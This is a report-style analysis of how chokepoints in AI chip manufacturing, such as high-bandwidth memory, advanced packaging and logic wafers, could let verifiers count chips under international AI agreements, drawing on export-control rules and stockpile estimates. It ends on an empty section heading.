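# Supply chain chokepoints beyond lithography as a basis for verifying frontier AI agreements

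## What a verifier needs to know, and how an AI chip is made

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months. An AI chip is a processor built for this purpose, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, together with the memory in its package. Most proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI rely on monitoring these chips, because few companies can make them and they are physical objects that inspectors can count. Governments would declare the chips they hold, and a verifier (such as an international inspectorate or the other parties' agencies) would check that nobody uses them for a forbidden training run. Such an agreement fails if a party secretly holds enough chips for a forbidden run, because it could train the model in an undeclared data centre while inspectors watched every declared one.

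One way to learn how many AI chips exist is to look at the factories that make them and at those factories' suppliers. Chipmaking has several chokepoints, meaning inputs that few suppliers can provide and that are hard to replace. The best known is the lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon. A government can use a chokepoint to deny a state the input, as export controls do, or to count the AI chips a state is making without restricting production. An agreement between parties that all continue to make chips depends mostly on counting.

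### The three tasks of verification

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the verifier's work into three tasks. The verifier must stop known data centres from carrying out forbidden runs, bring all new chips under monitoring as they leave the factory, and find hidden chips, which already existed when the agreement began and were never declared by their owners. Supply-chain chokepoints are relevant to tracking new chips, but they matter largely because hidden chips are so hard to find.

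Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a verifier could check the monitored sites. Cameras and power meters would run all the time, inspectors would have access to the chips, and the verifier could rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If doubts remained, it could cut the power to the building. None of this is possible at hidden sites, and the methods for finding them work well only on large ones.

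From above, the clearest sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with one stands out on a satellite image. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container. Software that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to spot data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore place the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Four missed sites are thin evidence for a threshold,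 and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimate rests on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

What a party could do with a site of that size depends on the agreement's limit on computation. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed number of arithmetic operations, somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. A site just under the detection limit, with ten thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed, would reach 10²⁴ operations in about three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷. Even the loosest limits will become less protective, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given capability requires.

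All this assumes that the owner makes no effort to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a hidden seabed site could in principle support a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that it is a poor choice because such runs need constant hands-on maintenance. Disguising the site as an ordinary industrial building is much easier, since equipment arrives in ordinary lorries and the staff don't attract suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

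Sales records are another way to look for missing chips, but they are also incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the large companies it follows. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are with Chinese customers and 3.36 million are with a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Many of these could probably be traced with more work, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million are truly unaccounted for.

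These figures almost certainly count H100-equivalents, not individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The difference matters to an inspector with a list of serial numbers, because Epoch AI counts one Google TPU v7 as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates separately.

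Tracking new chips would stop these gaps from growing. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the search for hidden ones has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. Another reason is that distributed training increasingly allows many small sites to act as one large one, and each site could be too small to notice. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise judges new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold and scattered.

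Growth in chip production also helps. Spending on chip components by the four leading American designers of AI chips rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Spending is only a rough guide to output, but if output grew at that rate every year, each year's chips would outnumber all earlier ones combined, and a count begun at signing would soon cover most existing chips. An agreement that froze production would give up this advantage, because the undeclared stock would remain as large a share of the total as it was at the start.

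### From quartz to server

Making an AI chip starts with growing a silicon crystal in a crucible, a bowl of very pure quartz glass. Japanese firms are prominent crucible makers, and the purest quartz sand comes mostly from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Crystal growers fill the crucible with polysilicon, which is highly purified silicon from suppliers in Germany, the United States and Japan, and melt it at more than 1,400 °C. They dip a small seed crystal into the melt and slowly pull it up. Silicon freezes onto the seed and forms an ingot, a single crystal 30 centimetres across. The heat wears out the crucible, so growers must keep buying new ones.

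Saws then cut the ingot into wafers less than a millimetre thick, and the manufacturer polishes them nearly flat. Five firms make 90% of the world's silicon wafers, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain. The big producers are in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea. At this stage, a wafer that will become AI chips differs very little from one that will become phone processors.

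The wafer then goes to a chip factory, or fab, which makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculation. The fab deposits a thin film on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive material called photoresist, projects a pattern onto it, etches away the unwanted parts and cleans the surface. It repeats this cycle dozens of times over several months. Photoresist comes overwhelmingly from Japan. The deposition and etching machines come mainly from the United States and Japan, and the lithography machines from the Netherlands. Suppliers in Japan, South Korea, Europe, the United States and China provide the gases and liquid chemicals. The industry labels its processes 7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm and so on, with smaller numbers meaning denser circuits. Leading AI chips use 5 nm and 3 nm processes. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, 92% of leading-edge fabrication takes place in Taiwan,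 where TSMC is the dominant producer. Samsung runs advanced fabs in South Korea, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that some American plants have started up with public subsidies. Each wafer yields dozens of usable AI dies.

Separate fabs make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of thinned memory dies connected by vertical wires. The stack sits beside the logic die and feeds it data quickly. Memory fabs use much the same wafers, chemicals and machines as logic fabs, plus equipment for bonding the layers. Three companies share the market: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.

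Advanced packaging joins logic and memory, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the logic die and the HBM stacks lie side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. The interposer sits on a substrate that connects it to a circuit board. Substrates come largely from Japan and Taiwan. TSMC holds about 90% of the market for advanced packaging and does most of this packaging in Taiwan. A failed attempt can ruin both the logic die and the memory, so a count of dies will always somewhat exceed the count of finished chips.

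Engineers test the dies on the wafer, to avoid packaging dead ones, and test each finished chip again after packaging. The test machines come mainly from Japan and the United States. Epoch AI assumes one to four weeks for testing and cutting up the wafer, then about eight weeks for packaging, assembly and the final test. It assumes that a logic wafer leaves the fab around ten weeks before the chip is sold, with a range of eight to fourteen.

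Contract manufacturers mount the finished chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks, adding network equipment, power supplies and cooling. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that Nvidia names in its annual report. Taiwan is again central, but factories in other Asian countries, the United States and Mexico also take part, and the number of components makes this part of the chain much harder to trace. Chips may also wait weeks or months after delivery to be installed, and Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers awaiting export approval. A verifier who counted only chips in data centres would miss these chips.

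The steps most specific to AI chips come in the middle of the supply chain. Quartz and wafers go into every kind of chip, whereas HBM and CoWoS go almost entirely into AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, therefore suggests that monitoring start with HBM, logic dies and the steps after them, together with key inputs such as the most advanced lithography machines.

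### Lithography and its limits

In lithography, a machine shines ultraviolet light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the photoresist. Shorter wavelengths can draw finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres or more. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a layer of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. A fab without EUV can still reach 7 nm by exposing the same layer several times on an immersion machine, but this takes longer and fewer of the dies work. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines and had 98.7% of the immersion market in 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Export controls have kept every EUV machine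 out of China.

As a tool of denial, this control limits how far a state can expand its output but does little about the output it already has, because machines already installed keep producing. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that China's 7 nm chips came from ASML machines that Chinese firms had stockpiled before the restrictions took effect.

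Lithography machines are hard to use for counting AI chips because they also print phone and laptop processors. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American AI chip designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. A verifier who knew only the exact capacity of every leading-edge fab would therefore have set an upper limit on those companies' output about nine times too high. Lithography also happens months before a chip is finished, so records of exposures would give early warning that production was rising but would not show how many of the dies later failed, went into storage or received memory.

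China is also working on its own machines. Potkin (2026) reported for Reuters in July that the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group had begun mass production of immersion DUV machines, with plans for about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The machines still need testing and fall far short of ASML's models. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five planned for 2026 with ASML's 130 a year. The 20 or so planned for 2027 are less than half the roughly 45 DUV machines that China imported in an average year between 2021 and 2024.

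Forecasts of what follows differ, partly because they measure different things. According to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), the bank UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years. AI Futures Project used ASML's history to forecast a harder milestone, domestic machines that make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale, for the mid-2030s. It published that forecast shortly before the news about Aishengna, which is a reason to expect that milestone somewhat earlier, although a factory can produce machines for years before chipmakers trust them with their best products.

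A Chinese EUV machine is further off. A prototype finished in early 2025 can generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip when Reuters described it late that year. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a light source that it says has 90% domestic components. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. It produces 15 watts, compared with several hundred in ASML's machines, and the light source is only one part of an EUV machine. UBS thinks China is unlikely to build an EUV machine within a decade, and the experts Jo (2026) consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* are also doubtful. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said a Chinese DUV machine drew attention some years ago, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

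## How to test whether an input is useful

An input that works well for denial may be useless for counting, and vice versa. Farrell and Newman (2019) describe the same two powers in banking and on the internet in *Weaponised interdependence*. They argue that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information passing through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect"). Counting chips is an example of the panopticon effect, and denying an input is an example of the chokepoint effect.

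A state may be able to collect information through a chokepoint but not deny others access to it, or the reverse. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could do both with the financial messaging system that banks use to arrange international transfers. On the internet, the US government could require the companies at the hubs to hand over data, but it had no institutions for ordering them to exclude other countries.

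Denying an input works when the target needs a long time to replace it. Counting chips requires that each one use a known amount of the input, so that a verifier can convert a quantity of input into a number of chips. The input must also be produced at few sites, and those sites must keep records that the verifier can check against another source, such as the buyer's receipts.

Denying a state an input can also make its purchases harder to count, because open purchases leave records. Sinica Podcast's *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching* describes how China's export licensing doubles as a surveillance system for Beijing, and Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, argues that licensed sales of weaker chips to China preserve American visibility. A complete ban ends those records, and the state turns to smugglers and domestic suppliers, whose sales are much harder for an outsider to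 see.

### Five tests

Most published methods for scoring chokepoints assess how vulnerable a country is to being cut off. Brookings (2025) treats a supply chain as a national security matter only if an adversary's disruption would quickly threaten lives, defence or essential industries, substitutes could not arrive quickly, and neither allies nor domestic investment could fill the gap in time. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) measures a country's exposure by the concentration of supply, the ease of substitution, the cost of switching and the time needed to replace the input. A verifier who wants to count chips must also know how much of the input goes into AI chips and how much each chip uses.

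| Test | Definition | How to measure it | What denial needs | What counting needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | Fraction of the input's world supply that goes into AI chips | AI chips made × input per chip ÷ world supply | High, to spare other industries | High, so that other uses cannot hide AI chips |
| Units per chip | Amount of the input used for each finished chip | Chip specifications and factory yields | Little importance | Fixed, or known for each chip model |
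| Number of sites | Places that produce the input | Company disclosures, permits, inspections | Few suppliers, all under cooperating governments | Few sites, none of them secret |
| Substitution time against stockpile cover | Time to make an adequate replacement in volume, against time that stocks last | Past cases, construction and approval times; trade and inventory data | Substitution much slower than the running down of stocks | No secret substitute during the agreement |
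| Leakage | Fraction of a controlled good that still reaches the state it is withheld from | Seizures, grey-market prices, mismatched trade records | Low | Very low, counting any supply that escapes the records |

### AI share

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four American AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 90% of the world's HBM by value, 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 10% of leading-edge (5 nm and 3 nm) logic wafers.

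Each share is an estimate of demand divided by an estimate of supply. To estimate demand, Epoch AI started with the number of chips of each model that the companies sold each quarter, which it infers largely from their revenue. It added chips that the companies built but did not sell, including 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H20s stranded by American export controls in 2025. It then shifted the totals back eight to ten weeks, to when factories used the inputs, and multiplied them by the amount of input in each chip, allowing for failed units.

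Epoch AI estimated the supply of each input differently. For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, about $17,500 at 5 nm and $20,000 at 3 nm, then scaled up the result, assuming TSMC has about 90% of world capacity. For CoWoS, it interpolated linearly between analysts' year-end capacity estimates. For HBM, it used memory makers' own market-size figures, about $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's shorter summary of the data uses different timing and rounding, and puts both HBM and CoWoS above 90% and logic at about 12%.

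None of this comes from factory records, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though the broad pattern is more secure. As a check, Epoch AI cites TrendForce figures for the same four companies, which add up to 95% of HBM by value. The AI share of HBM is probably above Epoch AI's 90%, because Chinese AI chips also use HBM and the four companies' total excludes them.

An input is a poor basis for counting AI chips if only a small share of it goes into them, because small errors about other products become large errors about AI chips. Suppose a verifier subtracts the logic wafers used in phones, laptops and other products from a known world total. If the result is off by 2% of all wafers, and AI chips use 10% of them, the estimate for AI chips is off by 20%. With HBM, if AI chips use 90% of the supply, the same error would shift the estimate by about 2%.

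A cheating state could exploit this. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) calculate that TSMC could make about 100,000 more Nvidia Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more Google TPU v7s by diverting 5% of the 3 nm wafers it plans to use for smartphones in 2026. This assumes that enough memory and packaging would be available. A 5% drop in smartphone production could easily pass for an ordinary dip in sales.

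Denying an input with a low AI share mostly harms other industries. A ban on leading-edge wafers would block chips for phones and laptops as well as for AI, and the supplier would lose those sales too. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four AI chip designers together. Camba describes a similar problem with China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets. Restrictions meant for foreign buyers also raise prices for China's own magnet and motor makers. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts relatively small spillovers from monitoring AI chip production.

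Denying a state such an input may also fail to reduce its AI chip production. If AI chips use 10% of the state's supply and the government gives them priority, the state could lose 90% of the input without making fewer AI chips. Chipmakers already have commercial incentives to prioritize AI chips. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC is giving AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026.

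### Units per chip and number of sites

Epoch AI's formulas also work in reverse, from inputs to chips. The number of chips that a quantity of HBM can make is:

chips = gigabytes of HBM × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per chip

For logic wafers:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × logic yield × packaging yield

where dies per wafer means the number of complete sets of logic dies, since some chips use more than one.

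The amount per chip can vary between models, as long as the verifier knows which models the factory is making. Nvidia's H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM and its B300 carries 288, so the same amount of memory could supply 3.6 times as many H100s as B300s. Published specifications give the amount for chips on open sale. For a chip that a state designs for its own use, inspectors would need to open one up.

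Yield is harder to establish because only the factory knows it. Epoch AI puts typical logic yields at 50% to 85%. A wafer with room for 60 dies would therefore give 30 to 51 good ones, and a fab that declared 30 while making 51 could hide 21 dies from every wafer. TSMC's mature version of CoWoS has yields of 95% to 99%, so a factory could hide far less there. Newer versions have lower yields, and yields generally improve with practice, so a verifier would have to keep updating the figure. Inputs that don't end up in the chip, such as cleaning gases, are a further difficulty because the amount used depends on how the factory runs its machines.

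An input made at fewer sites leaves inspectors fewer places to watch. Scher and Thiergart put the number of fabs necessary for AI chip production below 20. Economists more often measure the concentration of companies, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with three equal suppliers scores about 3,300. Krishnan, in *How to Score Economic Security*, counts any score above 2,500 as highly concentrated.

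That index is useful for denial, because denial requires a government to persuade or compel companies. It is a poor guide for counting, because a company with 90% of a market may have one factory or thirty. Krishnan also warns that public trade statistics describe industries, rarely show which plant supplies a part, and appear months or years late. A list of sites would have to come from the companies, with inspectors checking it.

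The list must also be complete. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fab for frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex for anyone to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. Secret production would become more feasible if a forbidden training run needed less computation. But they expect hidden data centres to become a problem well before hidden fabs do, since even a small fab is easier to find than a data centre.

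### The denial window

Market share is a weak guide to how long substitution would take. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* uses industry data from about 2021 to show that Japan had 88% of the market for wafer handlers, the machines that move wafers around a fab. But the technology is relatively simple, and the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also made them and could perhaps have expanded production. Dallas (2024) argues that judging chokepoints by market share makes American policymakers overconfident, because it assumes a simple supply chain in which the target has no other route to its goal. A state denied the best AI chips can sometimes reach the same goal with a larger number of worse ones.

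A better measure is the total time needed to replace the input, including developing the product, building a plant, getting chipmakers to approve it and raising the yield. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* lists approval periods, switching costs, inventories and construction time alongside market share as sources of chokepoint power. Money does not always speed up the work. Krishnan gives the example of American artillery shells. In 2022 the army wanted to raise output from 14,500 a month to over 100,000, and Congress provided nearly $5 billion, but four years later output had reached only 40,000. The United States had stopped making its own TNT in 1986. Records from sanctioned states give more direct estimates of substitution time, which vary widely.

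Stocks give the target time to make the replacement. Let S be the state's stock of the input and C the amount it consumes each year. With no new supply, the stock lasts S / C years, which is the stockpile cover. If smugglers supply a fraction L of yearly consumption, the state draws only C × (1 − L) from its stock each year. The stock then lasts:

denial window = S / (C × (1 − L))

Denial reduces production only if substitution takes longer than this. The length of the resulting shortage is the substitution time minus the denial window.

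In a hypothetical example, a state consumes 100 tonnes of a chemical a year and holds 120 tonnes when its suppliers cut it off. Smugglers bring in 20 tonnes a year, so L is 0.2. The state draws the other 80 tonnes a year from its stock, which lasts 1.5 years. If its own chemists need four years to make an adequate replacement, it faces a shortage of 2.5 years, during which it can run at a fifth of its normal rate on smuggled supplies. If its chemists need only one year, denial has no effect. Denial also has no effect if they need four years but smugglers bring in 70 tonnes a year, because the stock then lasts all four years.

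Suppose now that AI chips use only 10 of the 100 tonnes. The 20 smuggled tonnes are twice what AI chips need, so the state can keep making them indefinitely if it lets other industries go short. If AI chips use 90 of the 100 tonnes, the state can save little by rationing. It would need 70 tonnes a year from its stock to keep AI production going, and the stock would run out after about 1.7 years. Denying an input with a low AI share therefore tends to fail even when the input is hard to replace.

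The formula leaves out several complications. A state can also reduce consumption by recycling or switching materials. Krishnan estimates that roughly 40% of American gallium goes into civilian power electronics, where manufacturers could change materials or accept lower performance within months. Domestic production grows gradually, so a shortage eases before it ends. For machines, S is better thought of as the remaining working life of installed equipment, including spare parts, so a ban on new lithography machines takes a long time to affect existing output.

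Stocks are also hard to measure, because a state has good reason to build them before a ban. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2024, just before American controls on HBM exports to China took effect, about $2.65 billion of the $7.5 billion in HBM sold worldwide went somewhere other than the four American designers. That amount fell to about $940 million in the next quarter. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Samsung alone shipped around seven million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024. Epoch AI cautions that its quarterly figures are imprecise and that the amounts also include unused supply and modelling errors, but the jump and the fall both match the reported stockpiling. Civilian companies hold stocks too. Camba notes that Hyundai and Kia keep about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets.

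Leakage affects denial and counting differently. In the invented example, smuggling 5% of consumption would extend the denial window only from 1.2 years to about 1.26, after which the state would run at a twentieth of its normal rate. The same 5% could ruin a count. If a state made 10 million H100-equivalents a year and 5% of its HBM bypassed the records, it could build 500,000 that nobody had counted. Those would fill 50 hidden sites of 10,000 each, which is about the smallest size satellites can reliably detect. A state with a legal supply has less reason to smuggle, since it gains only if it wants to hide chips, but an agreement has to allow for that case. Estimates of past leakage come mostly from cases of denial, so they are an uncertain guide to how much would escape a count.

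### Concentration can change

The results of all five tests can go out of date quickly, because each describes an input at one moment. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to use just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, as Nvidia and others move to that process. These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10%, because they leave out 5 nm wafers and include the processors and network chips that accompany AI chips in a data centre. Still, they suggest that logic wafers are becoming a better way to count AI chips than they were in 2025, at least until designers move to the next process.

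A more serious objection is that controlling an input can change the result of the test. Camba argues that each use of a chokepoint weakens it, because the countries under pressure pay for alternatives, as Japan did after its 2010 dispute with China over rare earths. He makes an exception for American chip controls because, he says, the best chips keep improving and Chinese purchases help fund the next generation. He wrote this in January 2026. Later news of Aishengna's immersion DUV machines makes the exception look weaker for tools than for chips.

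A count needs an input to stay concentrated only for the years the agreement covers. Farrell and Newman give some reason to think concentration could last that long, since they find that hubs resist change in the short to medium term even if they eventually lose their position. But their evidence comes from banking and the internet, where users gain from joining the same network as everyone else. They expect this effect to be weaker in ordinary commodity trade with many suppliers. HBM has few suppliers but no comparable network, so their finding applies to it only in part.

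Unlike denial, counting can still work when new suppliers appear. A new supplier outside the control gives the target another source, but a verifier can add a declared supplier to the count. Secret suppliers are still a problem, as are states that openly replace their foreign suppliers for fear that those suppliers will move from counting to denial. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* raises the related worry that a country could join, build up its own AI chip supply chain and then withdraw. All of its declared chips would be counted until it left, but its factories would keep producing afterwards.

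## High-bandwidth memory

A processor can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994. It is especially serious for AI because a model must read its weights (the billions of numbers it learned in training) from memory again and again. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads from its HBM at about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so for a single user it can produce at most 48 tokens a second. The memory in a good ordinary server delivers around 500 gigabytes a second, which would allow about seven.

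Ordinary DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, sits in separate chips on the circuit board and sends data to the processor through fairly narrow channels. An HBM stack sits beside the processor, where there is room for many more connections. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) dates AMD's first work on the idea to the mid-2000s and SK Hynix's first HBM to December 2013. AMD used it in a gaming graphics chip in 2015, Nvidia announced a data-centre chip with it in 2016, and every major maker of AI chips now relies on it.

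HBM is also the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 52% of component costs for the four leading American designers in early 2024 and 63% at the end of 2025. If all the cost estimates were off by as much as Epoch AI thinks plausible, the 2025 figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%.

### How a stack is made

A memory fab starts with wafers of DRAM dies, much as it would for laptop memory. The main difference is the vertical wires, called through-silicon vias. An etching machine cuts thousands of deep, narrow holes into the silicon, and other machines line the holes and fill them with copper. The fab then fixes the wafer to a carrier, grinds away most of the wafer's thickness from the back, and etches off a little more silicon until the ends of the copper show. The finished dies are a few hundredths of a millimetre thick.

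These steps need specialised machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted their sale in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The controlled etching machines cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute, with depth varying by no more than 2% across the wafer. The machines that expose the copper must stop at the right thickness and correct for uneven grinding.

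Next, the manufacturer tests the dies and stacks the good ones, usually eight or twelve, on a base die that handles communication with the processor. Heat and pressure join tiny metal bumps on each die to the die below, and a resin fills the gaps. The manufacturer tests the finished stack and ships it to the packaging plant.

Stacking is difficult because the errors multiply. If each join succeeds with probability p, a stack of n dies works with probability:

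stack yield = pⁿ

If each join in a twelve-die stack succeeds 97% of the time, 69% of stacks work. At 89%, only 25% work, and each failed stack wastes twelve dies that had passed their tests. A newcomer can therefore be only slightly worse at each step and still lose most of its output, though real yields also depend on the quality of the dies.

### Three makers and the barriers to a fourth

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97% of HBM wafer production, according to Grunewald and Akula. All three have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines.

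ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, is the only serious candidate to enter the HBM market in response to the shortage. Besides its yield problems, CXMT depends on equipment imported from ASML, the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research, and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis that CXMT has probably bought enough of this equipment to keep making HBM through 2026 or 2027, after which expanding production and making newer generations would become harder. They also point to a gap in the American controls, which omit machines for hybrid bonding. This technique joins copper directly to copper without bumps, which makes the stack shorter, and future generations of HBM will probably need it.

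The last barrier is customer qualification. A chip designer tests a new supplier's memory in its own packages before ordering in volume, because one bad stack can ruin an expensive logic die and all the good stacks beside it. A low price is therefore not enough to win orders. Export controls lower this barrier inside China, because a designer who cannot legally buy from Samsung or SK Hynix has good reason to accept worse memory.

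### The rule of December 2024

BIS restricted HBM itself in the same rule. It took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions. The new entry in the American control list, numbered 3A090.c, covers HBM whose "memory bandwidth density" is above 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre. BIS defines the density as:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

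A typical stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, delivers about 820 gigabytes a second from about 110 square millimetres, or about 7.5 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A common type of graphics memory chip delivers 64 gigabytes a second from about 170 square millimetres, or less than 0.4. The threshold falls in the wide gap between HBM and other memory, and BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. BIS chose density over total bandwidth so that nobody could avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. The entry also covers any DRAM above the threshold, whether or not it follows the industry standard for HBM.

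Two of the three makers are South Korean, so the rule would achieve little if it applied only to American goods. BIS extended it abroad through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign goods made with certain American technology, software or machines. American tools are so widespread in fabs that BIS presumes every integrated circuit was made with at least one of them.

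Exporters need a licence to send HBM to China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to companies headquartered there, wherever they operate. By default, BIS refuses these licences, but it approves them for shipments to plants in China that belong to companies from elsewhere.

BIS also created *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* for older HBM, with a density below 3.3. The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly from the seller, who must ship it straight to the packaging plant. Unless the plant belongs to an American or allied company, it must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who checks that they contain as many stacks as the plant received. If the numbers differ by more than 1%, the exporter must explain the difference before releasing the chips or shipping any more memory. If it cannot, it has 60 days to report the case to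 BIS. The finished chips must also be too weak to qualify as controlled AI chips. The exception is narrow, and BIS expected only about ten reports a year, but it shows that a government can require companies to count individual stacks and account for all but very small losses.

The ban was still in force in late 2026, although the rules around it had changed. A temporary licence, which BIS set to expire on 31 December 2026, lets companies from outside China use HBM in certain manufacturing there for products bound for other markets.

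In January BIS (2026) eased sales of finished chips to China, moving some from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and processing power below a set limit. Nvidia's H200, which carries 141 gigabytes of HBM, meets both conditions, so a Chinese company may get a licence for an H200 but not for the memory inside it. Grunewald and Akula explain the policy as an attempt to draw Chinese buyers away from Huawei's chips, a plan that works only if Huawei remains short of good memory.

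The newest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes new controls on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, licence requirements for five more countries, and stricter checks on chips that fabs and packaging companies make for unapproved designers. BIS (2026) did not mention HBM when it announced the rule.

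### The stockpile

American officials had signalled the HBM controls for nine months before announcing them, and buyers then had four more weeks before compliance was required. According to Grunewald and Akula, Huawei and the internet company Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung before the announcement, and Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the final month. Epoch AI also estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, worth $1.4 billion, or about $200 each. The two estimates may not be independent, since both match the earlier SemiAnalysis estimate. None of the estimates comes from Samsung's records.

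Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks. The December shipments alone would supply:

7,000,000 stacks ÷ 8 stacks per chip = 875,000 chips

All 13 million stacks would supply about 1.6 million chips, the figure Grunewald and Akula give. Neither this figure nor the one for the December shipments allows for packaging failures. Elsewhere in the article, Grunewald and Akula assume that 70% of Chinese packaged chips work. At that rate, the December shipments would make about 610,000 working chips and the whole stockpile about 1.1 million.

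How long the stockpile of 13 million stacks lasted depends on how quickly China used it. If Chinese designers made a million working eight-stack chips a year at a 70% packaging yield, they would need 11.4 million stacks a year, and the stockpile would last about 14 months. At half that rate, it would last until early 2027. By giving notice before enforcing the ban, BIS effectively delayed the ban's main impact by one to two years.

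### China's own production

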